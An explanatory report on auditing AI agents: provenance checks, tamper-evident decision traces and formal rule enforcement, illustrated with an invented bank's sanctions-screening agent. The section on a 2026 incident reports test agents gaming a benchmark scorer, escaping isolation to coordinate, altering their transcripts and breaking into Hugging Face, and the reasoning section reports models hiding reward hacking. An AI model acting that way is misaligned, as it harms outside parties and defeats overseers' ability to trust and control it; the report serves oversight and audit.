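In this invented case, the agent proposes to release €12,000. The analyst who has to approve it recognises the recipient's name as an alias of a sanctioned company. The agent had searched the sanctions index and found no match. The bank orders a provenance audit.

1. **Make an inventory.** The team lists everything that the live system loads or connects to, using its current settings, network connections and permissions. An inventory copied from the approval documents would include only the components that somebody had remembered to write down.

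2. **Compare running hashes with approved ones.** The team computes the hashes on a separate machine, since an attacker who controls the live one could also alter the program that reports them. The prompt and all five tools match. The model's version name is unchanged, but the bank has no hash to compare. The sanctions index has no single approved hash either, because it is supposed to change every night. For a source like this, the bank approves the supplier, the file format and the loading script, and keeps each night's copy with its hash. The script matches, and the latest file has a valid signature from the vendor. However, the index contains 24,000 names, and on 2 June it contained 61,000.

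3. **Trace a sample back to the source.** The team picks 60 names at random from the index and finds all of them on the official sanctions lists. It then picks 60 names from the official lists and looks for them in the index, where 36 are missing. All 36 are aliases. On 3 June, the vendor had moved the aliases to a second file without telling its customers, and the bank's script was still loading only the first.

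4. **List the breaks in the chain.** Nobody at the bank had approved the new file format, so there is a break between the vendor and the index. The missing hash for the model is another gap, but it has been there since approval and did not cause this fault. The team records it separately.

5. **Decide what the breaks invalidate.** The tests of whether the agent recognises sanctioned names depend critically on the index, so under Srivastava's scheme their results no longer count. The evidence about the approval service needs only a review. The team also has to deal with past decisions. In the six working days since the change, the agent screened 120,000 payments. Ordinary name-matching software compares their recipients with the missing aliases and flags 180, which take the analysts 12 hours to review.

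Tracing in both directions exposed the fault. Tracing from the index to the official lists can reveal wrongly added names but not missing ones, so a team that traced only that way would have seen 60 matches out of 60.

The bank repairs the index by rebuilding it from both of the vendor's current files and repeating the tests. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked, but the index of 2 June lacks everyone added to the sanctions lists since then. The rebuild and tests take two hours, during which the agent may hold payments or refer them to analysts but not release them, so up to 4,000 payments have to wait. Afterwards, the bank adds an alarm that sounds if the number of names falls by more than 5% overnight. This alarm, which needs no cryptography, would have caught the fault on the first night.

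### A model behind an API

A customer who rents a model cannot compute the hash of its weights. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says whoever writes the inventory should in that case enter the hash as unknown. The bank can still record the provider's version name, the date and any published documentation, and compare outputs over time, as described earlier.

A provider could also sign a statement that links each version name to the hash of the weights served under that name. The bank could not compare that hash with the running model, so it would still have to trust the provider. But the statement would be specific, and the provider could not easily deny having made it. CoSAI's approach relies on this, because customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it.

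For stronger evidence, someone has to inspect the provider's systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean rooms", controlled environments for examining sensitive material, as one way to give auditors access. An auditor there could compare the hash of the weights on the live servers with the approved hash and tell customers only whether they matched. The result would hold only for the day of the visit, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison, preferably without warning.

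CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that a new inventory for every change could overwhelm the provider and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead obtain snapshots automatically through an API. The most useful addition for the bank would probably be an exact version identifier with every answer, which the bank's software could compare with the approved version.

### Undocumented training data

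If nobody kept the training data or recorded where it came from, auditors cannot recover that history years later. In its guidance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for each dataset's original sources, collection methods, processing and labelling steps, and, for synthetic data, the method that produced it. A developer can collect most of this with little effort while assembling the data. Hashing the dataset at the same time makes it possible to prove later which version a model learned from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a similar use of cryptographic credentials to reveal tampering with datasets, software and models.

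Few organisations could use a large language model if they insisted on complete records of its training data. It is more practical to mark the data as unknown and rely on other evidence. If the bank does not know whether the model was trained on poisoned data, it has more reason to test the model on difficult cases and to keep the payment limits outside the model's control.

The bank has no such excuse for data it supplies itself. If it fine-tunes a model on 5,000 past payments, it can record who selected them, who labelled them and which other payments it left out.

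### A model fine-tuned from another

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new files have completely different hashes. An auditor cannot tell from these hashes whether the new model came from the approved parent. The same is true of a quantized copy, even if it behaves almost identically to the original.

CoSAI recommends that whoever modifies a model sign the result and extend the record of its ancestry. A full record would contain the hashes of the parent model, the fine-tuning data and the new model, along with the settings and training code. An auditor could then check the parent's signature separately and do the same for each earlier model, back to the first in the chain. Some fine-tuning methods leave the parent's files untouched and store the changes in a small additional file. These models are easier to audit because the parent's hash still matches and the auditor has only one new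 file to trace.

A strong record of the last step does not make up for a weak record of an earlier one. SLSA grades each item separately from the components it depends on, so a level 3 build can include a component with no build statement. If the bank fine-tuned an unsigned model an employee had downloaded from an unknown account, its own careful records would begin with a file whose origin nobody could verify.

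Even when the bank knows the parent model, it still has to repeat the parent's tests, as it would after any major change of model. Fine-tuning on the bank's payments might make the model better at recognising front companies but worse at ignoring instructions hidden in an invoice.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the bank fine-tunes an open-weight model and pays a contractor to label the training examples. The contractor marks 200 payments to one front company as harmless. A manager unaware of this signs the finished dataset, and the training platform signs an accurate statement of how it produced the model. In the next audit, every hash matches and every signature is valid because nobody has altered anything since the manager signed, and the agent keeps releasing payments to the front company.

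CoSAI accepts this limit and says that producers still have to test and validate what they sign. SLSA likewise does not cover the quality of the source code or producers who intend harm. CISA says the author's signature on a bill of materials shows that nobody has changed the inventory, but not that the inventory is accurate or complete.

Once someone discovers the poisoned labels, good records still let the bank search for the dataset's hash, find every model trained on it and withdraw them all the same day. Without those records, it would have to treat every model it had fine-tuned as suspect.

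## Decision-trace audits: reconstructing what the system did

A bank learns from a provenance audit which prompt, tools and data its agent had on a given day. To find out what the agent did with them, auditors have to reconstruct individual decisions from the decision trace.

### What a trace has to contain

The table lists the fields of a usable trace, with an invented payment of €14,200 as the example.

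| Field | At the bank | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | The payment number that the ledger also uses | The link between the trace, the ledger and any later complaint |
| Versions | Model name, prompt 14, payment tool 3.2, that night's sanctions index | The means to find other decisions with the same fault |
| Inputs | The payment order and invoice exactly as the agent received them | The difference between an agent that misread good data and one that received bad data |
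| Tool calls | Each search, with its arguments and the answer that came back | The difference between a search for the right name and one for the wrong name |
| Retries | The first search timed out and the second succeeded | Signs of an outage, and the likely cause of any double payment |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what their screen showed | Proof that the analyst saw the relevant facts |
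| Final effect | The ledger entry for the money that left | The difference between an attempted payment and a completed one |
| Times | Start and end of each step, from a synchronised clock | Proof that the approval came before the release |

The software that carries calls between the model and its tools should write the trace, because a model can report a search it never made. The trace should include the tools' answers, since a frozen replay can't be run without them. These answers take up most of the space, but at an assumed 50 kilobytes per payment, the bank's 20,000 daily traces total only 1 gigabyte.

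### Making alterations visible

An employee who released a payment by mistake might want to edit its trace, and so might an intruder. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The logging software hashes each new record together with the previous result, so that every link depends on all the records before it:

link(n) = H(link(n − 1), record(n))

Suppose a toy chain starts at 0, and each new link is three times the previous link plus the payment amount, keeping only the last two digits. Payments of €20, €35 and €50 give the links 20, 95 and 35. If someone changes the second payment to €36, the links become 20, 96 and 38. A real chain uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256.

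An insider who controls the whole log could edit one record and then recompute every later link. The bank can expose this by sending the latest link to its external auditor every hour, because the recomputed link would differ from the auditor's copy. Edits made before the link leaves the bank would still go unnoticed, which is a reason to send it often.

To confirm that a chained log contains the first payment of the day, an auditor would have to recompute all 19,999 later links. Checking a single record with a Merkle tree takes far fewer steps. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. The bank sends the root to its auditor.

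With eight records, the proof that record 3 is included consists of three hashes: that of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final value equals the root. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold. Fourteen levels hold 16,384 records and fifteen hold 32,768, so a proof for one of the bank's 20,000 daily records needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor does not see any other customer's payment.

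### Events that nobody wrote down

Both structures protect only what the logging software received. If the software crashed for two minutes and recorded nothing, the chain would continue from the last record before the crash to the first one after it, and every link would be valid. A record that was false when written would also pass. Numbering the records helps a little, because a jump from 411 to 413 reveals a deletion, but it can't reveal an event that the logger never received and so never numbered.

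The bank therefore has to compare its traces with records that other systems keep. The payment ledger shows which payments went out. Network logs show which machines the agent's server contacted, including any missing from the traces. Tool logs show which requests arrived and what the tools returned. For an outside tool, the provider has to supply these logs. The comparison is useful only if the other records are independent of the traces. If one administrator could edit both the traces and the ledger, or if one faulty service wrote both, they might agree and both be wrong.

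To find missing traces, auditors have to start from the independent record, because a sample of existing traces won't include them. The same was true of the aliases missing from the sanctions index.

### An audit at the bank

The bank repeats the following audit every month. Its figures are invented.

1. **Draw two samples.** The auditor picks 60 payments at random from the list of orders that customers submitted. They then add 40 chosen for risk, such as releases just under €10,000, cases with several retries, holds that an analyst overruled and payments that led to complaints. The two samples need separate results, because only the random one supports an estimate for all payments. If all 60 traces are sound, the zero-failure bound puts the share of faulty ones below 5%.

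2. **Reconstruct each decision.** Someone who did not build the agent writes a short account of each case from its trace alone. The builders would fill gaps from memory without noticing. At ten minutes a case, this takes about 17 hours. The bank's internal audit department could do it, since Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to checks on logging and access controls. Internal auditors also report directly to the board, so the agent's builders cannot easily suppress their findings.

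3. **Reconcile a whole day.** Software compares every trace from one day with the other records. On the day it checks, 19,500 payments left the bank, and nine of them have no trace. The random sample of 60 had only about a 3% chance of including any of the nine.

4. **Classify the gaps.** The auditor sorts them by what is missing, because each kind needs a different response.

| Gap | What the auditor found | Response |
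|---|---|---|
| Event without a record | Nine payments left without a trace while the logging server restarted | Screen them again and stop releases whenever logging is down |
| Record without an event | Four traces end in a release, but no money left | Find out whether customers are still waiting for these payments |
| Records that disagree | The traces contain 60 sanctions searches that are absent from the index server's own log | Treat the recorded answers as unproven and repeat the searches |
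| Incomplete record | In two sampled cases, the approval has no time | Establish the order from the approval service's log, then repair the trace |

5. **Measure the delay.** For each fault, the auditor notes when it happened, when a record first showed it, when a person noticed and when someone acted. The nine payments left 30 days before the audit, although a nightly count of payments and traces would have revealed the problem within hours.

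The 60 disagreements are the most serious finding. When the index server was slow, the search tool had returned stored results from earlier searches, some of them two days old. The traces recorded these results accurately, and an auditor who read only the traces would have concluded that the agent had searched the current list.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed public account of a trace audit. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact the published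 text, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which had 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. From these, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal its answers.

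These conclusions depend on a test of whether the set of transcripts was complete. The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a much simpler rule and included every agent on the benchmark whose transcript mentioned the board's location.

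With the larger set, METR again drew 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, linked six more to an agent without finding the action, and could not explain one, although the rows of its results table add up to 101. METR concludes that its agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the share of unexplained messages.

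The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this by hiding known times and estimating each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Recording a time for every action, as the table of fields above requires, would have made these estimates unnecessary.

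At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain places where an agent made the record differ from what actually ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries. OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements appear to conflict, unless they refer to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and so could not address the difference.

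METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the message board but could not rule this out, because they had gained administrator rights by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

The investigators could read only a fraction of the text themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no deliberate deception by them but was not confident that it would have recognised it. An organisation in a similar position could at least use a different developer's model to read the traces, and plant a few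 known faults in them to measure how many the model finds.

### From the first alert to the explanation

OpenAI's account gives dates for several warnings, so readers can separate the time before detection from the time before anyone understood what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
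| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the benchmark, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
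| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI shows no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and recognise the link. OpenAI blocks the benchmark |

Nine days passed between the start of the compromise and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in it, and 23 between the June alert and the decision to block the benchmark. The monitoring tool had worked in June, and the responders had identified the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the board or grasp its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An auditor who measured only the time to the first alert would have rated OpenAI's response much too highly.

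Independent records eventually settled the question. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion itself. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

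Hugging Face also reconstructed much of the attack without OpenAI's transcripts. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, which lists about 17,600 recovered actions over five days. Hugging Face's staff took these from logs left on a server that the agents had used and matched them with logs from their own platform. A company whose agent acts on other people's systems should arrange in advance how to exchange such records, since the other side may hold the only trustworthy copy.

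An organisation also has to decide how much to investigate before reporting anything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner, such as which models were involved and which safeguards were active.

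### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more output from the same model, which may have reached its decision in another way. Auditors may be most tempted to rely on this part of a trace because it seems to explain why the agent released a payment.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The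 model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six test settings its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without hints by asking reversed pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

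The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much because the studies measured different things. A model that very rarely contradicts itself can still fail to mention a hint it used. The hint experiment is also a hard test of openness, since a model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out. A task that needs many steps probably makes the model write out more of its real reasoning.

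The July incident supports this. OpenAI reports that the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. METR found that at least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria came to around 50%. Both figures come from searching written reasoning, so they miss any agents that had this interest but didn't write it down. The gap between the estimates also shows why auditors should fix their criteria before counting.

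Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, fell in GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that relies on a model's written reasoning should therefore repeat its tests of that reasoning whenever the model changes.

At the bank, the auditor can use the agent's reasoning to find leads. If the agent wrote that a payment looked like part of a series, the auditor can look for the series. If it wrote that it had checked the sanctions list, the auditor has to confirm this in the index server's log. An incriminating passage deserves prompt attention, because a model is unlikely to invent one. A harmless explanation is much weaker evidence, so little is lost if it is missing from the trace. This matters because many providers of closed models give customers only a summary of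 the reasoning.

The bank can test whether an irrelevant detail influenced a decision by changing that detail in a frozen replay and checking whether the decision changes. This test does not require the reasoning.

### Logging duties and privacy

The EU AI Act contains three main duties on logs for high-risk systems, which will apply once the postponed deadlines arrive. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

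Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

The fictional bank's agent may well fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, and it does not mention sanctions screening. The bank would still have to keep records under anti-money-laundering law, generally for five years.

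The European Union's Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal or better protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. The Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not Article 26. Some makers of regulated products might therefore have lighter logging duties under the Act, while their customers would still have to keep any logs they control for six months.

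The Act does not specify what a trace of an agent's decision should look like. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in draft in 2025. The bank should check whether a final version exists before it settles its log format. A sensible format with the fields above will probably need only small changes to conform.

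Good traces also create a privacy problem, since they contain names, account numbers, invoices and the agent's suspicions about customers. The European Union states in the same Omnibus that its data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, and that law allows organisations to keep such data only as long as they need it. The bank therefore has to justify how long it keeps each kind of record beyond the six-month minimum. It might keep complete traces for as long as customers can dispute a payment, and only decisions, versions and times after that.

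Auditors' access needs limits too. Gomez and colleagues observe that access to technical records such as logs improves an audit but increases the security risk. The remedies they list include tiered access and permissions that expire. At the bank, the auditor would do most reconstructions with masked account numbers and could request the full number when a case required it.

The bank can delete records without losing tamper evidence if it builds the hash chain or tree from the records' hashes and stores the records separately. Removing a record from the chain itself would look just like an attack. With separate storage, the bank can delete the record and keep its hash, so the rest of the log still verifies.

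A hash alone can still reveal the record it was made from. Someone who knows everything about a payment except the amount could hash the record with every possible amount until one matches. An ordinary computer can test all million whole-cent amounts up to €10,000 within seconds. The logging software should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number together with the record. Nobody could then test guesses against the remaining hash, though the bank's data-protection officer would still have to decide whether the hash counts as personal data.

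## Formal constraint checking: proving or enforcing rules on behaviour

An auditor who reconstructs 100 payments by hand has examined 0.5% of the 20,000 that the fictional bank handles in a day. Software can check all of them against a rule if someone has written the rule as a formal constraint, which is one precise enough for a program to apply. People use "formal checking" for three activities, which recur at different times and give different kinds of assurance.

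| Activity | What it examines | When it recurs | What a clean result means at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | A mathematical description of a design, or the weights of a network | After each change to the design, the weights or the rule | No sequence of payments can get past the checker as designed |
| Runtime enforcement | Each action just before it happens | At every action, with monthly tests of the checker itself | No payment that went through the checker broke the rule |
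| Trace search | The decision traces of past actions | Monthly, and whenever someone adds or changes a rule | No recorded payment broke the rule |

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides assurance into stages: at design time, in operation and after a modification. The paper's example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Its controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. A program called a model checker goes through every state the described controller can reach, whereas a simulation tries only some. The proof covers only the controller as described, so if a real sensor reads too low, the robot may drive on. The researchers therefore also propose monitors that check the proof's assumptions during operation.

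A check can be called "formal" without proving anything. Zhao proposes a release gate that automatically compares records called Formal Safety Assertions with a safety policy and blocks any release that falls short. Such a record can contain a proof, but it can also contain a test score, such as 85% accuracy under a particular attack. The gate ensures that nobody forgets the test, but the score is still evidence from a test rather than a proof.

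### Writing two bank rules precisely

The bank wants to enforce its existing rule that no payment above €10,000 leaves without prior approval. To guard against split payments, such as the five of €9,000 described earlier, it adds a rule that no customer may send a new payee more than €20,000 within 24 hours.

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The approval rule needs only two of them:

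- G φ means that φ is true at every moment.
- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", means that ψ happened at some point and φ has been true ever since.

With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the approval rule for any payment p becomes

G ( release(p) ∧ amount(p) > 10,000 → ( ¬changed(p) S approved(p) ) )

In words, the bank may release a payment above €10,000 only if an analyst has approved it and nobody has changed it since. The original English rule did not mention changes, so someone could get approval for a €12,000 payment to a supplier, replace the account number and still comply.

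The rule on new payees is

G ( release(p) ∧ new(p) → total(p) ≤ 20,000 )

where total(p) is everything the customer has sent to that payee in the past 24 hours, including p. Basic temporal logic cannot add up amounts, so ordinary software has to keep the total. The bank also has to decide what "new" means (here, that the customer first paid this account less than 30 days ago), and whether two accounts with the same owner count as one payee.

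Some rules need rewriting before software can check them. For example, no record can show that the rule "every held payment eventually gets a review" has been broken, because the review might still come later. If the rule sets a deadline of two working days, software can detect a breach. It can't prevent one, because it can block a payment's release but can't make an analyst review the payment.

### A trace, event by event

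In this invented trace, one customer makes all the payments. K is a new payee, and the customer has paid M for years.

| Time | Event | Approval rule | 24-hour total to K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | Agent tries to release €9,000 to K | No approval needed | €9,000 | Released |
| Mon 11:30 | Agent tries to release €12,000 to M | No approval found | – | Blocked |
| Mon 11:52 | Analyst approves the payment to M | Approval recorded | – | – |
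| Mon 11:53 | Agent tries again to pay M | Approved and unchanged | – | Released |
| Mon 14:00 | Agent tries to release €9,000 to K | No approval needed | €18,000 | Released |
| Mon 16:20 | Agent tries to release €9,000 to K | No approval needed | €27,000 | Blocked |
| Tue 09:15 | Agent tries to release €9,000 to K | No approval needed | €18,000 | Released |

On its own, the payment at 16:20 is no different from the two earlier payments to K. The checker can block it only because it keeps a record of those earlier payments.

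By Tuesday at 09:15, Monday's first payment is more than 24 hours old and no longer counts. A launderer could therefore send €9,000 on Tuesday at 14:05 and again on Wednesday at 09:20. All €45,000 would have left in just over 48 hours without breaking either rule. A longer window would stop this, but it would also block more honest customers, such as someone paying a builder in stages.

The checker must also test the total and update it in a single step. Suppose K has received €9,000 and two more requests for €9,000 arrive together. If the checker reads the old total for both, it calculates €18,000 each time and approves both, and K receives €27,000 in total.

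### How a solver looks for a counterexample

Before using the checker, the bank can find out whether its design would let any sequence of payments break the rule. Engineers describe the design as a set of equations and conditions, add the condition that the rule is broken, and give everything to a program called a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, those values are a counterexample. If it establishes that no such values exist, it has proved that the design obeys the rule.

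Suppose the first design resets the total at the start of each calendar day. The solver looks for two payments less than 24 hours apart that the design allows and that together exceed €20,000. It might return €20,000 on Monday at 17:50 and €20,000 on Tuesday at 08:10, both with an analyst's approval. The engineers then replace the daily total with a rolling one. The new design allows a payment only if

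earlier total + amount ≤ 20,000

while a violation would require

earlier total + amount > 20,000

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the solver reports no counterexample. This result holds for every possible amount and time, which no number of test payments could establish.

Real designs have thousands of conditions. Many solvers choose a value for one unknown and derive what follows from it. When they reach a contradiction, they record which choices caused it, go back, and avoid that combination from then on. The search can still take too long, in which case the solver returns "unknown".

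### Blocking actions as the agent attempts them

A runtime checker sits between the model's output and the tool that acts on it. At the bank, it could work as follows:

1. The model writes a request to release a payment.
2. The checker looks up the amount, payee and approval in the bank's own records, because the agent may have described them wrongly.
3. It evaluates the rules. If it cannot reach the approval service, it treats the payment as unapproved.
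4. It sends the request to the payment tool, blocks it or refers it to an analyst, and records what it did.

This works only if the agent has no other way to pay, so the checker, rather than the agent, should hold the password for the payment service.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test and the response. In the paper's money-transfer example, the software asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. The other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is a poor choice for a hard limit because the model still makes the next decision.

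The researchers tried the language on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Test cases | With hand-written rules | With rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky instructions | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Rules caught 87% of risky code |
| Controls a robotic arm | 250 hazardous tasks | It completed none | Rules caught 71% of hazards |
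| Drives a car | 8 scenarios that led to traffic violations | It broke no law | It broke no law in 5 of the 8 |

Wang and colleagues say that their rules intercepted over 90% of risky code, but the rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The higher figure is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the fault. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robotic arm completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Results in ordinary use would probably be worse, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they then tested.

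The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of 10 to 25 seconds for the robotic and coding agents. At that speed, checking all the bank's payments would add at most about a minute of computing a day, far less than the time analysts spend on referrals.

The rules o1 wrote failed in ways a human reviewer could have noticed. One rule meant to prevent spills banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. A rule about driving in fog limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.

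Some conditions, such as whether an invoice looks forged, are too vague for ordinary software to decide. A developer can use a second AI model as the gate, like the two that Khatchadourian compared, but then that model needs checking too.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature, including claims about constraints that software enforces during operation. This suggests that the bank should promise that the payment service blocks unapproved large releases, but make no such promise about the agent's judgement.

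### Rules that a system cannot keep every time

The bank can enforce its approval rule on every payment because the decision rests with ordinary software. It cannot do the same for a rule about the model's own behaviour, such as how the agent responds when a sanctions search fails. For rules like this, a probabilistic contract states how often the system must comply, and sometimes how quickly it must recover from a lapse. The bank's contract might say that after a failed search, the agent must complete a search or refer the payment within three steps in at least 99% of cases:

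P ≥ 0.99 [ F≤3 resolved ]

Here F≤3 means "at some point within the next three steps". Abeywickrama and colleagues check such properties with PRISM, a model checker that works on a description of the system as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them.

Suppose the agent resolves a failed search with probability r at each step, independently. The chance that it does so within three steps is

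1 − (1 − r)³

If r is 0.80, this is 99.2% and the agent meets the contract. If r is 0.75, it is 98.4% and the agent does not. The calculation is exact, but r is estimated from tests. If the agent resolved the problem at 240 of 300 observed steps, the estimate is 0.80, but the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 0.76. The contract requires at least 0.785, so these data would not establish whether the agent meets it. At the same success rate, the bank would need about 1,800 observations to show that it does. The steps also may not be independent, since all three attempts will fail if the index server is down.

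A probabilistic contract is the wrong tool for a limit that must always hold, since it allows some breaches by design.

### What people can prove about a neural network

Researchers can also prove some properties of a network's weights, without relying on a separate checker. A typical property is that no small change to a particular image will alter the label the network gives it. The verifier can't test infinitely many possible changes one by one, so it works with ranges of inputs.

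Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU can be as high as 1, so its first upper bound for y is 2, which is too high to prove this. It then splits the range of x in two. When x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, which completes the proof.

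The leading tools combine this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, with much tighter bounds, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases in the worst case, although good bounds usually rule out most of these early.

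The winner of the 2025 competition settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082. But verifiers can be wrong. Under the stricter of two ways of judging counterexamples, three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample. Some counterexamples also broke the property on one machine but not on another, because of the rounding differences that complicate re-execution. For the same reason, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold in borderline cases on the chip that runs the model.

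The largest network in the latest competition has 138 million parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It classifies images, and its 18 test problems concern changes to the pixels of particular pictures. Its inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools solved all 18. The competition's dedicated test of vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models, uses networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

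Llama 3.1 8B, which is small for a language model, has 58 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks and over 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Specifying the inputs is another obstacle. A range of numbers can represent "every image within this distance of that one", but nobody knows how to represent "every invoice that contains a hidden instruction" in this way. A language model also takes each word it writes as input for the next, while most of these competition problems concern a single pass through a network. Sasaki and colleagues' report on ARCH-COMP, another 2026 competition, covers the harder task of checking a network that controls a changing system, where each output affects the next input.

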